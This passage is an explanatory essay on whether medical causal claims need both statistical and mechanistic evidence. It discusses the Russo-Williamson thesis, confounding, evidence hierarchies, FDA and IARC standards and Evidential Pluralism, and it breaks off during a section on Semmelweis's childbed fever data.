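# Do causal claims require both statistical and mechanistic evidence?

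## Correlations, mechanisms and causal claims

Two kinds of evidence can support a causal claim in medicine, such as the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Statistical evidence comes from comparing groups, as when researchers find that smokers get the disease more often than non-smokers. Mechanistic evidence concerns how the cause produces the effect, in this case through chemicals in smoke that reach the lungs and damage DNA. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether statistical evidence, however good, can establish a causal claim without evidence of a mechanism. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim normally requires establishing both a correlation and a mechanism that accounts for it, a position now called the Russo-Williamson thesis. Critics such as Jeremy Howick replied that doctors have accepted several treatments based on clinical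 studies alone.

Institutions differ in the evidence they require for causal claims. They include drug regulators, panels that write treatment guidelines, agencies that list causes of cancer, and accident investigators, some of whom now investigate failures of AI systems. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) weighs studies of cancer in people, studies in laboratory animals, and mechanistic evidence. Under its *Preamble* (2019), animal and mechanistic evidence are "not necessary" to place an agent in the top category, "carcinogenic to humans", if the human studies rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. If the human studies fall short of this, an agent can still reach the top category if there is both strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people and sufficient evidence from animals.

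The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recently given mechanisms more weight. Its traditional default was two clinical trials. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), writing as senior FDA officials, announced that one trial would normally be enough if other evidence confirmed it, and listed "mechanistic science" first among the kinds of confirming evidence. The agency issued a revised draft guidance in June 2026 that takes a similar approach, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Another FDA draft covers gene therapies for diseases too rare for a randomised trial, where much of the case for a therapy depends on its mechanism. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) explains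 that the developer must identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality, connect it clearly to the disease and target it directly.

### Correlation and confounding

Suppose that in some town lung cancer strikes 100 of every 1,000 smokers and 10 of every 1,000 non-smokers, and that coffee has no effect on it at all. Coffee drinkers in this town are more likely to smoke. Of 1,000 coffee drinkers 600 smoke, and of 1,000 people who never touch coffee 200 do. (All these figures are invented.)

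| | Smokers | Cancers among smokers | Non-smokers | Cancers among non-smokers | Cancers per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 coffee drinkers | 600 | 60 | 400 | 4 | 64 |
| 1,000 abstainers | 200 | 20 | 800 | 8 | 28 |

In the last column, coffee drinkers get lung cancer more than twice as often as abstainers. But the risk is 100 in 1,000 for smokers and 10 in 1,000 for non-smokers, whether or not they drink coffee. The whole gap of 36 cancers comes from the 400 extra smokers among the coffee drinkers, each of whom has an additional risk of 90 in 1,000. Smoking is a confounder here, meaning a third factor that is linked to both the supposed cause and the supposed effect and makes them vary together although neither causes the other.

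Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, builds this point into the definition of correlation. Let A be the supposed cause, B the supposed effect and C the set of potential confounders. A and B are correlated, in Williamson's sense, only if they are probabilistically dependent conditional on C. That is, for at least some value of C, the probability of B given A and C differs from the probability of B given C without A. In the invented town, both probabilities are 0.1 for smokers and 0.01 for non-smokers, so coffee and lung cancer are not correlated. The gap between 64 and 28 is only an observed correlation, meaning one found in the data. Getting from an observed correlation to an established one is hard because the sample may misrepresent the population and because C has to contain every plausible confounder, including those nobody measured.

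Real coffee drinkers resemble those in the invented example. In *Coffee Consumption and Lung Cancer Risk*, Narita, Saito and colleagues (2018) followed about 87,000 Japanese adults for an average of 17 years. Among the men, 43.4% of those who drank no coffee smoked, compared with 76.9% of those who drank five or more cups a day. After adjustment for age and area only, the men who drank the most coffee developed lung cancer at 1.88 times the rate of men who drank none. Adjusting for smoking as well lowered the ratio to 1.14 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), which is compatible with no effect.

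In the same study, coffee was still associated with small cell carcinoma, a type of lung cancer closely tied to smoking, after the researchers adjusted for smoking and everything else they had measured. The adjusted ratio was 3.52. Narita and colleagues offer more than one explanation. The adjustment may have been incomplete, since a questionnaire captures a lifetime of smoking only roughly, and about 92% of the men with this cancer had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years or more. Coffee may also contribute to the cancer through two of its constituents, gallic acid and pyrogallol, which can damage DNA. Or the result may be due to chance, as the group that drank the most coffee had only nine cases. Incomplete adjustment seems the most likely explanation, but the cohort's data aren't enough to tell which is right.

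Researchers can eliminate smoking as a confounder by studying only people who have never smoked. *Coffee and pancreatic cancer risk among never‐smokers* reports little or no association between coffee and pancreatic cancer in British women who had never smoked, based on 962 cases. This restriction leaves fewer cases, especially of lung cancer. In the Japanese cohort, only seven men who had never smoked and who drank three or more cups of coffee a day developed the disease.

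### What randomisation does and what it leaves open

Suppose a researcher could decide by lot which of the invented town's 2,000 people drink coffee. About 400 of the town's 800 smokers would be in each group, because the draw does not depend on smoking. The expected cancer rate is then 46 per 1,000 in both groups, and the spurious effect of coffee disappears. The great advantage of randomisation over adjustment is that the researcher need not have measured smoking, or even thought of it. Adjustment works only for confounders that someone has identified and measured.

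This balance holds only on average, so the groups in a small trial can still be unbalanced. If two groups of ten include eight smokers in total, a five-to-three split would be unsurprising, and it would by itself make the expected rates 55 and 37 per 1,000. Confounding is also only one possible explanation of an observed correlation. Williamson lists twelve explanations other than "A causes B". The remedies for them vary, as Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018) point out in *An Introduction to Mechanisms* for several of the most common ones.

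| Explanation of an observed correlation | What has happened | What makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | A third factor drives both variables | Randomisation; adjustment for known confounders |
| Reverse causation | The supposed effect produces the supposed cause | Random assignment; measuring the cause first |
| Performance bias | Carers treat the two groups differently | Blinding |
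| Detection bias | Assessors measure the outcome differently in the two groups | Blinding |
| Chance | The sample is too small | Larger trials; repetition |
| Fishing | Researchers measure so many outcomes that one differs by luck | Naming the outcome in advance |
| Temporal trends | Both variables rise over time for unrelated reasons, as coeliac disease and HIV did | Choosing variables without strong trends |
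| Overlapping meaning | The two variables are partly the same thing under different names | Choosing variables that do not overlap |

The FDA's old preference for two trials guarded against chance findings. At the usual threshold, an inert drug has a 2.5% probability of passing one trial, but only about a 0.06% probability (0.025 × 0.025) of passing two independent trials. This multiplication is valid only for errors that occur independently in each trial. If both trials compare the drug with an outdated treatment, or rely on an outcome that means little to patients, they share the same flaw, and Prasad and Makary are right that three or four such trials could still mislead.

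How much to trust a single positive trial also depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA makes this point explicitly in its June draft. Suppose developers test 10,000 drugs, and their trials pass 90% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. If half the drugs work, the trials pass 4,500 good ones and 125 useless ones, so 97% of the passes are correct. If only 1 in 100 works, the trials pass 90 good ones and about 248 useless ones, so nearly three in four passes are wrong. A well-supported mechanism, unlike one that merely sounds good, is one reason to put a drug's chances closer to 1 in 2 than to 1 in 100 before the trial starts.

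Even a flawless trial does not normally reveal how the drug works, and it does not show that the drug would work in patients unlike those who took part.

### Two senses of "mechanism"

Philosophers use "mechanism" for two different things. One is a complex-systems mechanism, which consists of parts and activities organised so that together they are responsible for some phenomenon. In the heart, for example, muscle and valves work in the right order to pump blood. The organisation can matter more than any activity of the parts. A chimney draws smoke out of a room although its bricks only stay in place. Williamson uses this example to show that a mechanism is more than a diagram of arrows from causes to effects.

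A mechanistic process is a continuous path through space and time along which something travels, such as the path of an electrical signal from an artificial pacemaker down a lead to the heart. Systems tend to operate regularly, whereas a process may happen only once. Many medical explanations need both. To explain a cancer, a researcher may describe the process that carries a chemical into the body, the failure of the systems that normally prevent damage, and the processes by which the tumour then spreads.

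Evidence of mechanisms comes from many places:

- experiments on cells or tissues outside the body (in vitro experiments)
- direct observation, through imaging or autopsy
- animal experiments, which work by analogy
- theory that other research has already confirmed, such as established immunology
- computer simulation
- clinical studies, for instance a trial that measures an intermediate step between the drug and the outcome

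None of these is automatically good evidence. Parkkinen and colleagues stress the difference between evidence of a mechanism and a "just-so story", a description of how something might work that no research supports. Good evidence for one step in a mechanism may also be weak evidence for the whole mechanism. IARC, for example, looks for ten "key characteristics" of carcinogens, including DNA damage, chronic inflammation and oxidative stress (an excess of reactive molecules that can harm cells). It treats oxidative stress with caution when it appears alone, because substances that do not cause cancer can also induce it.

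### General claims, single cases and precautions

The general claim "Aspirin relieves headaches" does not imply the single-case claim "Bob's aspirin this morning relieved his headache", because Bob's headache might have gone away by itself. In the invented town, 100 of 1,000 smokers get lung cancer, compared with the 10 expected at the non-smokers' rate. If smoking accounts for the difference, it caused most of those cancers, but we cannot tell from even such a large difference in rates which patients would have fallen ill anyway.

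Drug regulators make the distinction in their terminology. In the international definitions that the FDA publishes, an "adverse event" is any untoward medical occurrence in a patient who has received a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Accident investigators mostly deal with single-case claims, since they have to explain a particular crash rather than crashes in general.

On Williamson's account, establishing a causal claim means meeting the standard for using it as evidence when judging other claims. This requires high confidence both that the claim is true and that later findings will not overturn it. A claim can meet this standard and still be false. For example, it once seemed proper to say that researchers had established stress as the principal cause of stomach ulcers, but further investigation showed that it was not.

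Acting on a causal claim can require much less evidence than establishing it. If a measure imposes little burden, or if doing nothing could cause serious harm, it may be sensible to take the measure before anyone has established that it works. The rules for reporting suspected drug reactions during trials follow this logic. *Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials* traces how the FDA has worded them. In 1997 the agency expected companies to report a serious, unexpected reaction promptly if a causal relationship "cannot be ruled out". In its 2010 regulations, the agency changed the test to a "reasonable possibility", meaning some evidence to suggest that the drug was responsible. This test is stricter, but it still requires far less evidence than establishing that the drug caused the reaction.

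IARC's working groups identify hazards, meaning agents capable of causing cancer, and leave it entirely to governments to decide what to do about them. They do not grade risk, which is the probability of cancer at a given exposure. An agent in the top category is therefore one with strong evidence that it can cause cancer, but the danger at everyday exposures may be small.

### Evidence hierarchies

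Evidence-based medicine (EBM) is a movement to evaluate medical evidence explicitly, so that doctors choose treatments based on the best available research rather than habit or authority. Its best-known tool is the evidence hierarchy, a ranking of study types. *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Howick, Chalmers and colleagues, 2011) ranks evidence about whether a treatment helps as follows.

| Level | Type of evidence |
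|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review of randomised trials, or of n-of-1 trials (repeated tests in a single patient) |
| 2 | Randomised trial, or observational study with a dramatic effect |
| 3 | Non-randomised study that follows a treated group and a comparison group |
| 4 | Case series, case-control study, or comparison with past patients |
| 5 | Mechanism-based reasoning |

Users may move a study down the ranking for poor quality, imprecision or inconsistency with other studies, and up for a large effect. Published hierarchies also vary, enough that the compiler of the database *Hierarchies of Evidence* wrote a doctoral thesis on the variation. Several prominent ones, however, rank laboratory work low. Williamson cites a teaching hierarchy from the SUNY Downstate Medical Center in New York that puts animal and in vitro research below expert opinion, and notes that GRADE, a widely used grading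 system, tends to overlook mechanistic evidence from outside clinical studies entirely.

Supporters of this low ranking can point to fatal mistakes. Doctors once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, reasoning that a baby on its back might choke on vomit. Comparative studies later showed that the advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths. Doctors also gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such patients often have irregular heartbeats and are at higher risk of sudden death. When researchers ran a randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, they found that the drugs increased mortality.

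Parkkinen and colleagues accept these cases but argue that nobody had properly examined the evidence for the supposed mechanisms. In the heart case, there was little reason to think that fewer irregular heartbeats would mean fewer deaths. Their reply is fair, although a weak link in a mechanism is easier to spot after a trial has exposed it. They also identify a real problem with level 5 of the Oxford table, where a plausible guess about choking babies and decades of careful laboratory work would both count as mechanism-based reasoning. The EBM+ consortium wants to extend EBM so that reviewers grade mechanistic evidence as openly as they already grade trials.

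## Deciding whether a causal claim needs an established mechanism

Even if reviewers graded mechanistic evidence as openly as they grade trials, they could still accept some causal claims without knowing that any mechanism links the cause to the effect. Russo and Williamson think that accepting claims on that basis would normally be a mistake. Part of the controversy over their thesis comes from misreadings, so it helps to start with its exact wording.

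### What the Russo-Williamson thesis requires

As Williamson states it, anyone who wants to establish that A causes B in medicine normally needs to establish two things:

1. A and B are correlated, even after allowing for potential confounders.
2. There is some mechanism that explains instances of B in terms of A and can account for the correlation.

The second condition requires evidence that a mechanism exists, but not knowledge of its details. A doctor in the invented town could meet it for smoking by showing that something in smoke reaches the lungs and damages them, without knowing which chemical is responsible. Working out the details is only one way to establish that a mechanism exists. The original paper was less clear about this. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick 2011) quotes its statement that scientists need "the mutual support of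 mechanisms and dependencies", which seems to require a mechanism that somebody has already described.

The mechanism must also be strong enough to account for the size of the observed difference. Smokers in the invented town have 90 more lung cancers per 1,000 people than non-smokers. If the only mechanism anyone could find would produce one extra cancer per 1,000, the other 89 would be unexplained, and a confounder might be causing them.

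The word "normally" allows for two kinds of exception. One is overdetermination, where a cause makes no difference because the effect would have happened anyway. Removing the backup cause would usually reveal a correlation, but Williamson describes a case where this fails. An unstable atom decays to its ground state, C, through one of two intermediate states, B or B′, but never both. The state it enters causes it to reach C, but P(C|B) = P(C|B′) = P(C). Nobody can remove B′ to compare atoms that enter B with atoms that don't.

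The other exemption is for absences. A doctor's failure to treat a patient can cause the heart to stop, but no physical process can start from a treatment that nobody gave. One can at least say that the treatment would have kept the heart beating through some mechanism. This answer fails when only the cause is an absence, as when failure to treat leads to a blood clot, because with treatment there would have been no clot for a mechanism to produce. Williamson leaves open how to amend the thesis for such cases and thinks they cause little trouble in practice. The exemption is quite wide, though, since missed doses, late diagnoses and vitamin deficiencies are all absences.

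### The argument from rival explanations

Russo and Williamson's first argument starts from the many possible explanations of an observed correlation.

1. A correlation in the data may be due to chance, confounding, performance bias, detection bias, time trends or overlapping meanings, rather than to A causing B.
2. Some of these rivals imply that the population contains no correlation at all. Others can survive even when the correlation is genuine. There may be a confounder that nobody could have suspected, or the two variables may be one thing under two names, as "phthisis" and "consumption" were both names for tuberculosis.
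3. Establishing a correlation therefore doesn't establish that A causes B.
4. If A does cause B, some mechanism links them and accounts for the correlation.
5. So establishing that A causes B requires establishing a mechanism as well.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fifth doesn't follow. A correlation supports a causal claim once the rival explanations are eliminated, by whatever means. Howick argues that good study design can eliminate them. Randomisation, blinding and naming the outcome in advance all work without anyone asking how the treatment works. A rival explanation can even involve a real mechanism. If carers in an unblinded trial look after the treated patients better, a real mechanism leads from treatment to recovery, but it goes through the extra care and not the drug.

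Williamson illustrates the argument with IARC's assessment of mobile phones. The largest study, INTERPHONE, had found a correlation between the heaviest phone use and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study confirmed it. The evidence of a mechanism was weak, and according to Williamson, this is why IARC thought the correlation was most likely due to chance or bias and did not treat the causal claim as established. But IARC's rules don't require mechanistic evidence if the human studies are strong enough, so either better human studies or better evidence of a mechanism could have established the claim.

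Hormone replacement therapy is a more awkward case for Russo and Williamson, because it once had both statistical and mechanistic support. Howick describes a study that followed 2,656 women who took oestrogen and 3,437 who did not for at least ten years. Those who took it seemed less likely to die of any cause except cancer. Researchers had also proposed a mechanism, in which oestrogen lowers blood lipids, widens blood vessels and makes clots less likely. Doctors prescribed the therapy widely until 2002, when a large randomised trial pointed to harm, including more heart disease and stroke. Many women in the trial were over 60, however, and some researchers still believe that the therapy protects women in their fifties.

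A defender can reply that nobody had really established either the correlation or the mechanism, which seems right. But a better study, not a closer look at the mechanism, exposed the mistake.

In the earlier data, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Howick rightly treats this as a sign of confounding. Hormones don't protect anyone from murder, so the two groups of women probably differed in other ways that affected their risk of dying. But this inference depends on knowing that no mechanism leads from oestrogen to a lower risk of murder. Williamson makes the related point that researchers need some knowledge of mechanisms to decide which confounders to look for and whether a treatment is likely to lead to performance bias. So even a purely statistical study relies on background knowledge about mechanisms, though it requires far less than an established mechanism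 for the claim under test.

Whether a mechanism or another study would help more depends on what might be wrong with the studies already done. Take again the 10,000 drugs of which only 1 in 100 works. Suppose that regulators add a second hurdle after the first trial, and that researchers find convincing evidence of a mechanism for 80% of the good drugs and 20% of the useless ones. (These percentages are invented.)

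| Second hurdle | Good drugs passed | Useless drugs passed | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 248 | 27% |
| Evidence of a mechanism | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| Second trial with independent errors | 81 | 6 | 93% |
| Second trial that repeats a flaw behind 200 of the false passes | 81 | 201 | 29% |

If a second trial's errors are independent of the first's, the second trial is much better than evidence of a mechanism. If both trials share a serious flaw, the second adds almost nothing, while the mechanistic evidence helps as much as before, provided that it doesn't have the same flaw. The argument from rival explanations is a good reason to look for a mechanism when the existing studies could all be wrong in the same way, but not a reason to require one every time.

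### The argument from explanation

The second argument concerns what doctors do with causal claims.

1. Doctors use causal claims to predict and to intervene. If smoking made no difference to the rate of lung cancer, giving it up would not help. So a causal claim implies a correlation.
2. Doctors also use causal claims to explain, for example when they explain a patient's cancer by the patient's smoking.
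3. To explain something in medicine is to point to a mechanism that actually produced it. So a causal claim also implies that a mechanism exists.
4. Nobody has established a claim without also establishing what it implies.
5. So establishing a causal claim requires establishing both a correlation and a mechanism.

This argument concerns mechanisms specifically, so it avoids the gap in the first one. Its weak point is the assumption that one must identify a mechanism before accepting a causal claim. Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, rejects that assumption, though he accepts that a general causal claim implies that a mechanism exists. He calls finding mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method". People in Turkey knew for centuries that water turns the spirit raki cloudy without knowing why. Similarly, one can know that something is holding up the floor without knowing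 what it is.

Russo and Williamson can answer that they never required anyone to identify the mechanism, and that the raki drinkers could be sure that one existed. But the drinkers could presumably be sure only because they had seen water turn raki cloudy so many times. Their belief in a mechanism rested on the causal claim, so it could not also be part of their grounds for that claim. This is consistent with Step 4, which implies that someone who has established the claim has also established that a mechanism exists, but not that they did so first or from separate evidence.

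Broadbent also sees a regress. Every mechanism consists of smaller causal steps, such as smoke damaging DNA and damaged DNA leading to a tumour. If we must identify a mechanism before accepting a causal claim, we must also identify the mechanism behind each of these steps, and so on. Either we never finish, or we reach steps that have no further mechanism and so cannot be accepted. Requiring only that a mechanism exists avoids the regress, as long as researchers can sometimes infer its existence from statistical evidence, without separate mechanistic evidence.

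One can also reject step 3. Broadbent suggests that a cause can explain an outcome by accounting for the difference between cases where the outcome occurs and cases where it doesn't. Dirty water explains why some people caught cholera and their neighbours did not, even to someone who has never heard of bacteria. A cause can also have a known mechanism and explain very little. Oxygen is a cause of every car crash, and we understand how, since engines and drivers both need it, but no investigator would report it as the explanation.

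### Weaker and rival standards

The strong version of the thesis, stated above, requires researchers to establish that a mechanism exists. Donald Gillies, a philosopher of science, proposed the weak version, which requires only that the mechanism be plausible. Howick and Broadbent hold that clinical or epidemiological studies can suffice. The Johannesburg thesis goes a little further by accepting either kind of evidence without the other.

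| Standard | Excellent trials, but nobody knows how the drug works | Well-understood mechanism, but no comparative studies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong thesis | Established only if the trials also establish that some mechanism exists | Not established, unless the evidence of the mechanism also establishes a correlation |
| Weak thesis | Established if background knowledge makes a mechanism plausible | As for the strong thesis |
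| Studies can suffice | Established | Sometimes established |
| Johannesburg thesis | Established | Can be established |

Howick points out that doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and that the mechanisms of general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation are still unclear. Whether such cases refute the strong thesis depends on whether a trial can itself be evidence that a mechanism exists. Williamson told Howick in correspondence that it can, and worried that they were misunderstanding each other. Howick could not see how this could avoid circularity. If Williamson is right, he and Howick will agree about most drugs with excellent trials, and the strong thesis is less demanding than it first appears.

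For Gillies, a plausible mechanism is one that general background knowledge supports, even if nobody has tested the mechanism itself. In 1976, for instance, scientists already knew from experiments that some chemicals cause tumours, and some of the many chemicals in cigarette smoke were likely to reach a smoker's lungs. This definition answers the worry that a clever researcher can invent a mechanism for almost anything. It is less clear what the weak thesis implies for a surprising discovery when background knowledge is too incomplete to suggest a mechanism. For treatments that seem implausible, Howick recommends examining the studies themselves. If a treatment keeps showing an effect in unbiased studies, we should become less sceptical. If the effect appears in some studies but not others, we can reject the claim without considering mechanisms.

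The Johannesburg thesis separates establishing a causal claim from understanding it. Either statistical or mechanistic evidence can establish a claim, which is enough for prediction. Explanation requires understanding, and a mechanism is central to that. This is a neat reply to the argument from explanation, because it keeps the link between explanation and mechanisms without requiring a known mechanism to establish a claim.

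Mechanistic evidence alone can mislead, because evidence for one mechanism, however good, does not rule out others that work against it. Suppose a heart drug prevents 20 deaths per 1,000 patients by steadying the heartbeat but causes 30 by some other route. A researcher who understood only the first route, even perfectly, would conclude that the drug saves lives, when it causes a net 10 deaths per 1,000. A statistical study measures the net effect of all the routes. Mechanistic evidence can be enough without statistics only if researchers have good reason to think that no counteracting mechanism matters, and they rarely have one for a drug that acts throughout the body.

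Establishing a causal claim on only one kind of evidence may be more common outside medicine. Claveau (2012), in *The Russo-Williamson Theses in the social sciences*, examined research on how a country's institutions affect its unemployment rate. Researchers in this field draw heavily on both statistical and mechanistic evidence, but Claveau found that they had established one of the three causal claims he analysed on mechanistic evidence alone. One claim from one field is limited evidence, and a defender of the Russo-Williamson thesis could deny that the claim was established. When Claveau wrote, a defender could also have replied that the thesis was about medicine, but Williamson now applies it to the social sciences as well.

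Claveau sees nothing special about the combination of statistics and mechanisms. He thinks researchers use both because varied evidence is generally better than more of the same. Howick is willing to accept a similar view, that a claim is less likely to be spurious if both kinds of evidence support it. But he correctly adds that this is no longer the Russo-Williamson thesis, which requires both kinds of evidence and doesn't just give a reason to prefer having both.

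### Wilde's dilemma

Michael Wilde, a philosopher of medicine who is sympathetic to the thesis, has argued that its supporters face a dilemma. If they keep the strong version, they have to explain away an apparently clear counterexample, since epidemiologists seem to have established that smoking causes lung cancer when the mechanism was only plausible. The weak version lets researchers establish a causal claim without establishing that a mechanism exists. But on the supporters' own account of explanation, a causal claim implies that a mechanism exists, and nobody can establish a claim without establishing what it implies. So if they adopt the weak version, they lose the argument from explanation, one of their two reasons for holding any version of the thesis.

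Wilde's solution comes from the theory of knowledge. Someone who has examined many emeralds, all of them green, can come to know that all emeralds are green, even though the sample does not guarantee it. Once they know this, they can use it as evidence, from which it follows that the next emerald will be green. They therefore have more evidence after gaining the knowledge than they needed to gain it.

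Wilde treats causal claims in the same way. To establish that smoking causes cancer, researchers need an established correlation and at least a plausible mechanism, as the weak thesis says. Once they have established the claim, they have also established that a mechanism exists, as the strong thesis requires, because the claim implies one.

An obvious objection is that the researchers start without enough evidence to establish a mechanism and end up with an established one, although they have done no further experiments. Wilde replies that scientific theories regularly go beyond the evidence that led scientists to accept them. He also suggests that a claim is established if and only if it follows from what we know. On this view, coming to know that smoking causes cancer is enough to establish that some mechanism links the two.

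The proposal is consistent, and it fits both the smoking case and the argument from explanation. But only the entry requirement matters to someone judging a new claim, so in practice Wilde's compromise amounts to the weak thesis. The strong half could also lead a panel to count the same trials twice. If the panel accepts that a drug works and infers that some mechanism must exist, it cannot then cite that mechanism as further support for the drug.

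The weak thesis seems the most reasonable default among these standards. It doesn't exclude the causal claims about aspirin or smoking, and it still makes reviewers pause when a correlation conflicts with most of what scientists know. Reviewers should set it aside, as Howick suggests, when many unbiased studies of different designs keep finding the same effect.

### Evidential Pluralism and its critics

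The present form of the thesis is called Evidential Pluralism. Yafeng Shan and Williamson set it out in a 2023 book that extends it from medicine to the social sciences. Wilde (2025), in *Evidential Pluralism and accounts of establishing*, considers their definition an improvement. First, it refers to a "mechanism complex", which includes any mechanisms that work against the main one, so a heart drug that also kills through a second mechanism would no longer qualify. Second, it distinguishes what researchers have to establish (a correlation and a mechanism) from the studies they should examine. These are association studies, which test for the correlation, and mechanistic studies, which test for features of the mechanism, though a single study can be both.

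Wilde objects to how Shan and Williamson define "establish". They keep the standard described earlier, under which a claim needs strong prior evidence but can still turn out to be false. Some philosophers think that only truths can serve as evidence, and others think that one can establish something simply by seeing it, without prior evidence. Wilde supports Evidential Pluralism but would prefer a definition that all of them could accept. The dispute makes little difference to a review panel, because whether the panel is said to have established a falsehood or mistaken it for knowledge, it will find out when new evidence comes in.

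*Evidential pluralism, epistemic causality and mixed methods research* (2025) is another sympathetic critique of the theory. It accepts that the theory justifies mixed methods research, which combines quantitative and qualitative studies, but argues that the aim of explaining things well supports such research equally strongly. If so, social scientists can have good reason to study mechanisms without believing that causal claims require them.

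A more serious criticism concerns the drug industry's financial interests. In 2019 Bennett Holman called EBM+ a "friction-free" account of medicine, meaning that it concentrates on the logic of inference and ignores the industry's influence. Howick argued the same year that giving mechanisms more weight would help companies avoid the cost and delay of trials. Jürgen Landes and Daniel Auker-Howlett raised a similar concern in 2024. The critics' examples include the drugs for irregular heartbeats that increased mortality. More recently, the FDA gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab largely on mechanistic evidence that Holman and a co-author considered weak, and the drug was later abandoned.

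A related worry is that Evidential Pluralism leaves more to discretion. A rule such as "approve the drug after two positive trials" leaves little room for pressure. Evidential Pluralism instead requires a series of judgements about particular features of the mechanism, the correlation, the mechanism as a whole and finally the causal claim, and a company could try to influence each of them.

Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, a group that includes Williamson and Wilde, have replied to these criticisms in detail. They make several points:

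- Reviewers who have to examine every relevant study have less room to pick the convenient ones.
- Association studies and mechanistic studies tend to have different biases, so each can act as a check on the other.
- Mechanistic studies may be freer of industry funding.
- "Mechanistic" is not a study design. A mechanistic study can be a randomised trial, an animal experiment or a computer model, and reviewers can assess each for bias with a tool suited to its design.
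- Panels can limit discretion with strict procedures and rules on conflicts of interest, as IARC does.

The second point is the most persuasive because a check with independent errors can catch a mistake that another trial with the same flaw would miss, as the table of drugs illustrates. The other points depend more on how reviewers behave. Rules on conflicts of interest, for example, would protect an ordinary review of trials just as well. The group illustrates its case with a trial review of face-mask mandates, but a better test would be to give the same evidence to panels working under each system and compare how reliable their conclusions are.

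It also matters whether mechanistic evidence supplements trials or replaces them. The strong thesis requires an established correlation as well as a mechanism, so someone who applied it properly would not have accepted the heartbeat drugs on their mechanism alone. In this sense, the critics blame the thesis for a practice inconsistent with it. But regulators can adopt one half of the thesis without the other. Under the FDA's one-trial default, mechanistic science can replace a second trial, and Howick and Holman have reason to watch this kind of change.

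### The replication crisis

Evidential Pluralists also present their theory as a remedy for the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings disappear when other researchers repeat the studies. Williamson (2025), in *Is causal inference just statistical inference?*, attributes the crisis partly to a change in how researchers view statistics. In the mid-20th century, they commonly regarded statistics as one aid to finding causes, but since about the 1990s more of them have treated the search for causes as a purely statistical problem. Some correlations normally fail to replicate, but this becomes a crisis when scientists have already announced them as causal, because established claims then keep failing. If researchers also had to establish a mechanism, they would announce fewer causal claims and so have fewer to retract.

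It is plausible that a field that requires more evidence before calling something a cause will retract fewer causal claims. But the claim that the purely statistical view contributed to the crisis rests mainly on the fact that the crisis arose while that view was spreading, and Williamson himself lists "temporal trends" among rival explanations. He describes a mechanism, the leap from association to causation, but doesn't compare fields that took the statistical view with fields that did not. By the standard of Evidential Pluralism, his claim is not yet established.

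Williamson mentions other remedies, such as stricter statistical thresholds, more replication studies and better control of bias, and calls them commendable but perhaps not enough. Jones and colleagues argue that Evidential Pluralism sets a stricter standard than orthodox reviewers do, because those reviewers count a treatment as effective if the confidence interval for its average effect excludes zero, even when further research could well change the estimate. This is a little unfair to orthodox reviewers, since those who use GRADE also rate how certain they are of an estimate. A stricter standard can also exclude effective treatments. In the example of the 10,000 drugs, requiring evidence of a mechanism removed about 198 useless drugs, but it also removed 18 that worked.

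## Checking the requirement against causes of disease found before their mechanisms

Requiring a mechanism would also have delayed the acceptance of some true causal claims. The two sides argue mostly about childbed fever and lung cancer, because in both cases good statistics came decades before anyone could describe in detail how the cause worked.

### Childbed fever in Vienna

In the 1840s the General Hospital in Vienna had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in Clinic 1, and midwives trained in Clinic 2. Childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth, killed about 10% of the mothers in Clinic 1 but little more than 3% in Clinic 2 (Scholl 2012, *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*). Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor in Clinic 1, came to suspect that he and his colleagues were carrying something on their hands from autopsies to the women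 they examined. The midwives did no autopsies. In mid-May 1847 he had the staff of Clinic 1 begin washing their hands in a chlorine solution.

Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the clinic's death rates from his records.

| Period | Practice in Clinic 1 | Deaths among women admitted | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
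| July 1840 to October 1846 | Autopsies, no chlorine | 2,117 of 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | Few autopsies, no chlorine | 75 of 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | Autopsies, no chlorine | 57 of 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 | Chlorine from mid-month | 36 of 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | Chlorine | 122 of 6,189 | 2.0% |

The second row is awkward for Semmelweis's hypothesis, because the death rate more than halved before anyone used chlorine. He explained that another assistant, Breit, had replaced him for those months, and that Breit and his students rarely attended autopsies. The rate rose again when Semmelweis returned. This pattern fits his hypothesis well, but he worked out the explanation afterwards.

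Clinic 2 didn't use chlorine, but its death rate also fell by more than half, to 1.3% in 1848, the same as in Clinic 1. Something else was probably reducing deaths in both clinics. It can't explain most of the drop in Clinic 1, though, because the rate fell by about 10 percentage points there and only about 2 in Clinic 2.

Other comparisons helped exclude rival explanations. Women went to one clinic or the other according to the day and hour they arrived, which is a little like random assignment, although healthier women may have been better at timing their arrival to avoid Clinic 1. Before the washing began, Clinic 1 had sent many sick women to other wards, where their deaths did not count in its figures. Semmelweis said these transfers then stopped. Stang and colleagues calculate that even if the transfers had continued, the clinic would have had to transfer another 360 dying women in 1848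 to hide a death rate as high as that of 1846. The hospital had even exchanged the wards of the two clinics, and the deaths moved with Clinic 1 to its new rooms, which is strong evidence against bad air in the building.

### What Semmelweis thought and why colleagues rejected it

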